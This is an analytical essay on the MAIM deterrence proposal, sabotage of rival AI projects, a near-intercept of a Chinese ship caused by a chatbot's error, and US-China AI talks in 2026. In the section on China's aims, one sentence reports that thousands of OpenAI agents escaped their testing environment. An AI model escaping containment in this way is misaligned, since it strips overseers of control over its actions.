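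Iran's nuclear programme is the best precedent, because foreign governments have attacked it with both software and bombs. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges by changing how fast they spun. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium.

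In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. According to a leaked early American intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. In July the Pentagon publicly estimated the delay at one to two years. Iran then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was. The United States was at war with Iran by the spring of 2026.

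The largest attack delayed the target country by perhaps two years, by the attacker's own estimate, even though that country had no nuclear weapons and little ability to defend its airspace. Afterward, the attackers also knew less about what remained, which is a bad sign for a strategy in which sabotage is supposed to lead to inspections.

Sabotage could work better against AI than against uranium enrichment in some ways and worse in others. A year is a very long time in AI, and the victim might be slow to rebuild if its rivals blocked supplies of the best chips. But a developer can copy a trained model to another site, which it couldn't do with a centrifuge hall. If a copy survives, the developer still has the project's main achievement after an attack destroys its computers.

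Delaying a project may also be enough for a rival. If the United States is three months ahead of China and sabotage delays the American project by six months, China takes a three-month lead, and the American bid for dominance has failed even though the project survives. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM also counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it too narrows the gap between rivals.

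Delaying a rival's project by sabotage works well if the danger is domination, which depends on how far one side is ahead of the other. It works less well against loss of control, because a reckless project that starts six months late can be just as reckless. Its owners may take fewer precautions to make up the lost time. If China is ahead after the delay, the United States also has a reason to sabotage China.

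### Why a rival might carry on anyway

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack. The possibility of recovery makes their objection stronger, because an attacked state might rebuild its project and so may end up better off than a state that stopped and gave up its goal.

In the previous section's invented example, a state risked an AI industry worth 5 to gain another 20, and did better to hold back if sabotage was more than 80% likely to work. If a sabotaged project still had a 10% chance of recovering and winning, sabotage would have to be more than about 89% likely to work to deter the state. If that chance were 20%, the bid would be worth 5 even if sabotage were certain to work, the same as holding back. With any higher chance of recovery, the threat of sabotage would no longer deter the state.

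Abecassis expects that, to deter a rival, states would have to threaten other industries as well as its AI project, or even threaten general hostilities. This moves MAIM from denial towards punishment and makes escalation much more likely.

Abecassis sees some reason for hope because governments tend to be cautious. A government that expects to lose an enormous investment might hold back even if the gamble looked favourable. But the novelty of superintelligence could push leaders to take risks they would normally avoid. The United States government also doesn't run the country's leading projects, and it might let companies continue because it fears that any intervention would end its chance of winning.

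Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because it would slow that state down and might steer it towards safer methods. This aim is more modest than preventing a bid for dominance, and probably more realistic. But a state that responds by protecting its project may become harder to influence next time.

### When only missiles would work

Protecting AI projects from sabotage could create the situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, in which only missiles can stop a project. If a state fixes its software, screens its staff and guards its chip supply, its rivals have to choose between doing nothing and doing something close to war.

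Iran followed roughly this path over 15 years. It built the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, out of reach of most bombs. The campaign against its nuclear program used a computer worm around 2010 and the heaviest American bunker-busting bombs in 2025. Much else had changed in between, so nobody can say that hardening alone caused the bombing, but it left anyone who still wanted to stop the work at Fordow by force with few milder options.

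A state might harden its AI projects without thinking about MAIM. Companies have to protect their models from criminals and competitors, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want models kept from terrorists. Much of this security also keeps out foreign saboteurs. A company may be able to guard a model's files closely while leaving the power supply or cooling exposed, but it would struggle to justify this to its investors.

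The commenter who defends MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that vulnerability won't last by itself, and argues that states that value the stability should deliberately preserve it. They would keep their computers in a few large centres, even when they could spread them out, and choose not to harden them. The nuclear powers did something similar when they limited missile defences in the ABM Treaty. But that treaty left populations vulnerable to an attack that everyone expected never to come, whereas under MAIM governments would leave their most valuable industry open to attacks that they expected fairly often, at least on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder.

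Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation against any sabotage. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would also preserve the chance of an outright American victory, which some Americans won't want to give up.

The most dangerous period under either plan could be while facilities are still being hardened against sabotage. A half-built bunker may be an easy target, but a rival that can sabotage a project this year and not next year has to decide whether to act before it knows if the project is a threat.

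### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI chatbot's error caused a false report to circulate in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made them look like ordinary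 analysis.

The public account of the episode rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon and the command's Pacific branch did not respond to requests for comment.

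Someone caught the mistake before anyone boarded, but accounts of the CNN story differ on who it was. Schuler writes that officials found it when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. Feng's (2026) *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* agrees with Schuler, whose version makes more sense because the analyst had used the chatbot to write the report.

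The episode shows how a state could attack a harmless AI project without hostile intent or panic, although it had nothing to do with a race for superintelligence and boarding a ship might not have led to war. An analyst might ask a chatbot whether activity at a Chinese data centre looked like a recursion, and get a confident answer in the proper format. The officials in the episode had time to check because ships are slow. A cyber command with software already in place could act much sooner, and would have no cargo to inspect first.

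False alarms would be a problem even with fairly good intelligence, because real recursions should be rare. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a recursion, and an agency detects 90% of the real ones but also raises the alarm for 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 27% of its alarms would be right. If the government thought missing a recursion was nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it should attack whenever an alarm had more than a 10% chance of being right. Since 27% is above that threshold, it would act on every alarm, and nearly three quarters of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

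If a second source with the same error rates also raised the alarm, the chance that the alarm was right would rise from 27% to 87%, provided the two sources made their mistakes independently. This is why Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that intelligence agencies should keep checking information against several sources. AI makes this harder because two analysts may unknowingly ask the same model and get the same mistake. According to Schuler, the US military has no single standard for verifying what AI produces, even though the Pentagon announced a strategy in January 2026 to become an "AI-first" force.

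Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the technology industry is too absorbed in imagined disasters to notice this near miss, which happened under direct human supervision. That is a fair complaint about public attention, but under MAIM the two dangers are connected, because fear of a rival's superintelligence would lead a government to act on a doubtful report.

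### From sabotage to war

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of retaliation could deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI project before the threat of sabotage deters the rival from pursuing it. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination later rather than risk nuclear war now.

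Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same evidence to argue that vague red lines deter. If the American threat has kept rivals away from the power grid, it might also keep them away from American data centres, and then MAIM wouldn't restrain the country most likely to attempt a recursion. If the threat hasn't deterred anyone, it is weak evidence for vague red lines. A defender of MAIM could answer that a quiet cyberattack on one AI project is far less serious than a national blackout. That is true of the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but the upper rungs are more serious attacks, so there is more reason to doubt that rivals would carry them out.

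Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival's project will end with the rival dominating it, and that nuclear war would be ten times as bad as domination. A cyberattack that reduced the 40% to 20% would be worth it only if it added less than 2 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. A missile strike that reduced it to 10% would be worth it only if it added less than 3 points. A covert cyberattack could plausibly meet that test, but a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory probably couldn't. If the government thought nuclear war was only three times as bad as domination, the limits would rise to about 7 and 10 points, and the missile strike would become a more believable threat.

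MAIM is therefore most credible where it does the least damage. Governments might well carry out small acts of sabotage, but these may not stop a determined rival, and a sensible government would hesitate to order the attacks that might. If projects also become resistant to cyberattack, the credible part of the threat would disappear.

Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to. Each might reason that if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, the rival will attack, so it had better attack first. Jervis described similar pressures among the vulnerable nuclear forces of the 1950s, when a first strike could destroy the weapons the victim would have used to retaliate. Sabotaging a data centre, by contrast, leaves the victim's hackers and missiles intact, so the attacker gains little protection by going first. The spiral would become much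 more dangerous if a project was about to produce AI that could disable the rival's means of sabotage, because the rival would then lose its chance to act by waiting.

### Whether any race would be as dangerous

Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of these objections by attributing the problems to the race for superintelligence. They argue that states in such a race would spy on each other, panic and consider sabotage even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and that MAIM at least offers them an escalation ladder, talks about red lines and a route to inspections.

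The reply is convincing on several points. AI progress would be hard to observe, and recursion could be fast, with or without MAIM. A government that feared domination might attack a rival's project even if it had never read about deterrence, and would be more likely to blunder if the two sides had never discussed what they would regard as a threat. MAIM could well be an improvement on an unrestrained race in which everyone already fears the worst.

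But some of the dangers come from MAIM itself. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments now see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable. MAIM depends on that view changing, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will. However, a government that accepts sabotage as self-defence will find it easier to order, including in response to a false report. Under MAIM, states would also leave their projects exposed, so a mistaken attack would do more damage.

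Hendrycks and Khoja say escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. That seems too strong. Wildeford and Delaney think a government might fail to recognise a decisive lead or be too unsure to react. This could be very bad for the country that fell behind, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to war. Persuading every government that a recursion threatens its survival would make domination less likely and sabotage more likely, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

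The reply also assumes that the race goes ahead. That makes it a weak answer to Abecassis, who wants states to stop well before a recursion, and to Mazarr, who wants mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Their proposals may be harder to achieve than MAIM. But if the dangers come from the race, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, that is also a reason to try to avoid it.

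## What rivals believe about each other's aims

Whether governments can avoid a race depends partly on what each thinks the other wants. State A in the worked example would hold back only if it was at least 60% confident that B would too. Real governments have to judge this from speeches, budgets, trade rules and spies' reports, and they may be too suspicious of a rival or too trusting.

### How suspicion can confirm itself

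Suppose A is 70% confident that B will hold back. As a precaution, A restricts sales of advanced chips to B, and B starts stockpiling chips and building its own factories. A's analysts think a state planning to race would do this 90% of the time, and a state planning to hold back only 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, A's confidence should fall to 44%, so A starts to race.

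The 30% figure is too low, because a state whose supplier has just cut it off would probably stockpile chips whatever it was planning. If the right figure was 80%, A's confidence should have fallen only to 67%, still enough for restraint. A's analysts forgot that A had provoked the behaviour they were trying to explain. This is an easy mistake, because a government knows that its own precautions are defensive and tends to assume that its rival knows this too.

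The restrictions also change the debate inside B. Officials who wanted talks now look naive, and those who wanted a crash programme can say they predicted this. If they win the debate, B really will race, and A's analysts will think they were right from the start.

Something similar may have happened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and crack down on chip smuggling. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Chinese state media denounced the slowdown as a ploy to delay China's AI. Anyone in Beijing who favored a slowdown would have had to argue that the proposal was sincere despite the chip restrictions.

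### The bomber and missile gaps

The United States badly overestimated Soviet forces twice in the 1950s. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same few heavy bombers past foreign observers more than once. American intelligence then forecast as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960, and Congress paid for more B-52s. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200.

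American fears of a missile gap followed the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Some American forecasters predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and American intelligence estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States already had.

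Analysts made these errors partly because they worked out what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that they would produce it. The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the errors worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He wanted to hide his country's weakness, but he helped to provoke an American build-up that left it further behind. AI companies that tell investors they are close to superintelligence could harm their own governments in a similar way, by provoking rivals.

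Better intelligence didn't reverse the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1970. McNamara admitted in his 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, but he defended the decision to build it because the Soviet Union could have built far more missiles than it did. Nobody can say how much of the later Soviet programme was a response to the American one, since Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid another humiliation like the Cuban missile crisis.

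### A treaty partner that cheated

Trusting a rival can also go wrong. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

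In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

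The people who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme thought the United States was cheating. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. Earlier visits would have made the Soviet programme harder to justify, though they might not have stopped it.

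The United States suffered little from its misplaced trust in the Soviet Union, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A government that wrongly trusted its rival over AI could lose much more if the rival gained a decisive lead. Undue suspicion could also do more harm than it did in the 1950s, when it led mainly to extra bombers and missiles, because in an AI race it could lead to a system that nobody controls. The Soviet case is therefore a good argument against relying on promises that nobody can check, but it gives little reason to assume the worst about every rival.

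### Race rhetoric

Talk of an AI race was already common when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the risks of such talk separately from those of an actual race. They warned that racing could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which builds on their work, argues that talk of a race makes safety precautions, cooperation and dialogue between research groups less likely even if no race exists.

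This argument concerns what rhetoric could do, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China announcing ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. But American politics has since provided some evidence for the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes politicians and companies invoking the race with China to oppose regulation at home. They present the loss of some privacy and security as a temporary sacrifice for a lasting lead, which the United States could later use to set the rules.

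Companies that build AI stand to gain from this story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes them promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One of its examples is Alexandr Wang, who has long argued that the United States must beat China at all costs. Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid for monopoly would invite sabotage. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to sell exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's bomber estimates fit that description well.

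But an interested party can still be right. The critics are also less independent of each other than they may appear. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research behind the Transformer article. Rendall and colleagues also quote his conclusion that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes "almost entirely" from people associated with the United States. That conclusion needs checking against what China says and does.

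### What China seems to want

China clearly wants to be a leader in AI. Observers disagree about whether its government is trying to be the first to build superintelligence or mainly wants to spread useful AI through the economy and the armed forces.

China's published plans mostly point to adoption. The "AI Plus" plan, which the cabinet issued in August 2025, sets headline targets of 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The latest five-year plan sounds more competitive. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes its call to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", but a government could write that with either aim in mind.

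China's spending also looks modest for a country in a race. In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Microsoft alone was then planning to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. But low spending is weak evidence of China's intentions, because American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying many of the chips they want, and might have kept spending almost as low even if China were desperate to race.

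Chinese officials have become more open about the danger of losing control of AI. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not be allowed to keep improving themselves without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a similar red line. An internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment. However, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, focused on foreign threats in a September 2026 essay, writing that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyberweapons.

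Specialists disagree about China's aims. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign, in what China says or does, that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also find less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. By contrast, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) says that both countries see the AI race as decisive for military, technological and economic power. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* says that Chinese laboratories are just as focused on superintelligence as American ones, but that China more often presents AI as a source of economic gain.

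These accounts are easier to reconcile if the government and the companies have different aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has publicly said the company's goal is superintelligence, but that doesn't mean China has a national programme to build it. Most likely, Beijing wants broad technological leadership and fast adoption, and tolerates companies with more ambitious goals. This could change quickly, because the party has a lot of power over those companies and could use their work for its own ends.

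The Soviet example is a reason for caution about what China does in secret. But a hidden race to superintelligence would need much more computing power than a biological weapons laboratory, and China has only about a seventh of the computing power the United States has. China could hide its intentions much more easily than it could hide a project big enough to overtake the American companies.

### What the United States seems to want

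The American government talks about a race much more openly. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Donald Trump said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He accepted that there could be "guardrails" but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI. According to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), he also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

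Chinese analysts can find many more statements like these. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Trump's instruction to write an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The US government's habit of calling all AI "Super Intelligence" could also lead an analyst in Beijing to mistake a policy on ordinary AI for a national project to build superintelligence.

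American actions are less consistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on powerful chips and has let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first superintelligence would be decisive would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build one. Trump also agreed with Xi Jinping in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI.

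Trump didn't explain what winning means. It could mean reaching superintelligence first, but it could also mean selling more chips and software than China, which is much less frightening. The evidence better fits a government that wants to stay ahead and make money than one with a settled plan for domination. That may not reassure Beijing, because American companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and the government is mostly letting them.

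The two countries therefore look more alike than either tends to admit. Both governments say they want to lead, and companies in both countries say they want superintelligence. An American official knows from experience that the White House and Silicon Valley often want different things, but may treat a Chinese company's ambitions as the Communist Party's. A Chinese official could just as easily mistake Meta's ambitions for the American government's.

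### Export controls as signals

Export controls affect what a rival can build and what it believes about the other side's aims. American officials present chip controls as a way to keep advanced AI out of Chinese weapons, while Chinese officials tend to see them as an attempt to hold their country back. Both have a point, since controls aimed at weapons also slow civilian AI.

In late September 2025, the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, and said it would review case by case any exports intended for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day. At the end of October, Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

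That exchange escalated quickly but also stopped quickly. Each government could see exactly what the other had imposed and whether it had been suspended. Suspicion about a secret research programme would be much harder to resolve through mutual concessions, because a government could not easily check whether its rival had stopped.

Relaxing an export control doesn't necessarily reassure a rival, especially when the government relaxing it says it wants to make the rival dependent. When the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its less powerful H20 chip to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." Within weeks, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials were discouraging companies from buying it.

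By September 2026 the American and Chinese governments were suspicious of each other's moves. After American agencies accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States punished the laboratories. American officials also complain that China sends spies to unofficial talks between academics and retired officials. China has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI, but one adviser to its government thinks it may drop this demand now that its laboratories have released several impressive models. If so, China may find it easier to talk when it feels less far behind. In November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who said new American curbs on AI chips were among the things testing the truce between the two countries.

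### What wargames and surveys can add

Researchers can't experiment on real governments, so some run games in which people act as governments. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without seeing the others' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included someone with expert knowledge of AI.

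In quite a few games, the side that was falling behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare. When players reached one, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply or cheat, and usually at least one cheated. Agreements drafted hastily near the end of a game did especially badly. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strong verification.

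The evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the recollections of three facilitators, who had also helped design the game, and on written records of only 17 games. They don't report how many attacks or betrayals occurred. The game also has a last turn, after which nobody can punish a cheat, so cheating is more attractive than it would be between governments that expect to keep dealing with each other.

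Of the 35 games that took place in a known country, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The results are therefore better evidence of how Western AI specialists expect China to behave than of how it would behave. Still, the games left the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to war. They also came to think that a successful agreement would have to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments, which suggests that fear of losing power altogether drove much of the conflict in the games.

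RAND has run a larger series of exercises. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions using nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants face a national security crisis involving advanced AI and work out how the United States should respond. Because everyone plays an American official, such exercises can show how Americans interpret a rival's actions, but not how Chinese leaders would react to the American response.

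*Human vs. Machine* (2024) used a wargame that was closer to a controlled experiment. It put national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which American forces had a new AI-enabled weapon, and randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. It also gave the scenario to language models, whose choices could be more aggressive than the experts', so governments have reason to be careful about asking chatbots what a rival intends. But the game started after a military crisis had begun, so it provides little evidence about whether states would race to develop AI.

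Surveys of the public mostly cover topics other than rivals' aims. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), for example, covers support for military AI in nine countries. In its American sample, 689 people gave an average rating of 4.88 on a scale from 1 to 7 to six military uses, including finding possible targets for air strikes. These ratings don't show what respondents believe about China's aims, because someone could approve of those uses out of fear of China or simply because they want a capable army.

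In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race rhetoric directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults. They gave some of them one of three short arguments about an AI arms race with China. The first urged the United States to stay ahead, the second warned of the dangers of a race, and the third appealed to common humanity. People who read about the dangers clearly favored cooperating with China over investing more in military AI. The other groups, including those who read the argument for staying ahead, supported the two policies about equally.

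That result is encouraging for people who want to warn about a race, and it gives little support to the idea that a single nationalist message turns the public against cooperation. But the participants read one short text, faced no consequences for their answers, and took part years before AI became a major political issue. Leaders hear such messages constantly, often from companies that profit from them. Many respondents also saw no contradiction between arming and cooperating, and both governments now roughly follow a policy of doing both.

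## Talks, warning channels and other measures without enforcement

Governments that compete and cooperate at the same time need ways, such as confidence-building measures, to keep an accident from turning into a fight. Lonergan defines these measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that neither side escalates by mistake. The measures don't limit what either side can build.

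Each measure gives certain people certain information in order to prevent a specific mistake:

| Measure | What each side discloses | Who receives it | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Its leader's intentions in a crisis | The other leader | Acting on a guess because a message came too late |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement | What its ships are about to do | Nearby captains and the other navy | Colliding, or taking a manoeuvre for an attack |
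| 1988 agreement on missile launch notices | The date and area of a test launch | The other side's notification centre | Taking a test for a nuclear strike |
| 2026 US-China AI incident channel | Serious incidents involving its AI | Not public | Taking an AI accident for a state attack |

The information also has to reach the people who might make the mistake. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after telling Russia about it in advance, but nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already active by the time they saw it was heading away from Russia.

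### What the hotline and the naval agreement achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington. He later announced the withdrawal of the missiles on public radio because the usual channels were too slow. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It was a teleprinter link, because written messages gave leaders time to think and left less room for mistranslation.

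The hotline had its first serious test during the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when leaders used it both to help avoid a misunderstanding and to make threats. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

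The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with more ordinary dangers. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often aimed guns at each other, flew low over each other's ships and cut across their bows. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The 1972 agreement did not require either country to give up ships. It required captains to keep clear, use agreed signals, announce dangerous exercises in advance and stop simulating attacks. Officers from both navies met regularly to go over complaints.

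By most accounts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to far fewer after the agreement. Relations were also improving in 1972, so the agreement wasn't the only cause of the decline. But the two navies continued to use it when relations worsened around 1980, which suggests they found it useful. It couldn't stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet government disputed their right to be there.

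The naval agreement had two advantages that an AI agreement may lack. A captain could see at once whether the other ship was obeying the rules, and both captains would be in danger if it wasn't. When AI agents break into a foreign network, the victim may not know for weeks who sent them, and the people responsible may be in no physical danger.

### American and Chinese talks since 2024

US and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This was a small concession, because neither government was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision. The agreement also didn't cover AI that might inform the decision, for example by analysing signs of an attack. China had acknowledged this wider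 danger in 2021, when it warned in a position paper quoted by Lonergan that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

Trump and Xi restarted the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. On the weekend of 19 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue, meaning the first within the trade consultations. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency".

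Holding AI talks within trade talks made the AI talks easier to start, but it also made them depend on the trade relationship. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily end too.

Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days after the New York talks. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

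The next round of the dialogue was due in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The headline of Sputnik's report on the speech, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), could suggest that the round had begun, but Bessent was only describing the creation of the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the talks had still not begun a week later.

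It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI during their hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Xinhua's report of the meeting nor the coverage of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a working session between specialists. The dialogue is not publicly known to have produced a definition of an incident, a testing standard or a reporting procedure.

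### Two accounts of the same meetings

Each government published its own account of the Washington summit, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages about the dialogue from both. For Shenzhen, the closest comparison is between Xinhua's official report and what Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
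| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, September | Absent from the passage on the dialogue | AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Military AI, November | Humans must be involved in decisions | No mention |

The September accounts agree on what the two sides had set up. However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses only "AI". The difference matters because an official in Beijing who gets an urgent warning about a "super intelligence incident" needs to know that it might concern an ordinary chatbot.

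The November accounts differ more seriously. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report does not mention an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted such an agreement among the trip's main achievements.

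Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign, which governments are unlikely to leave to a machine even without an agreement.

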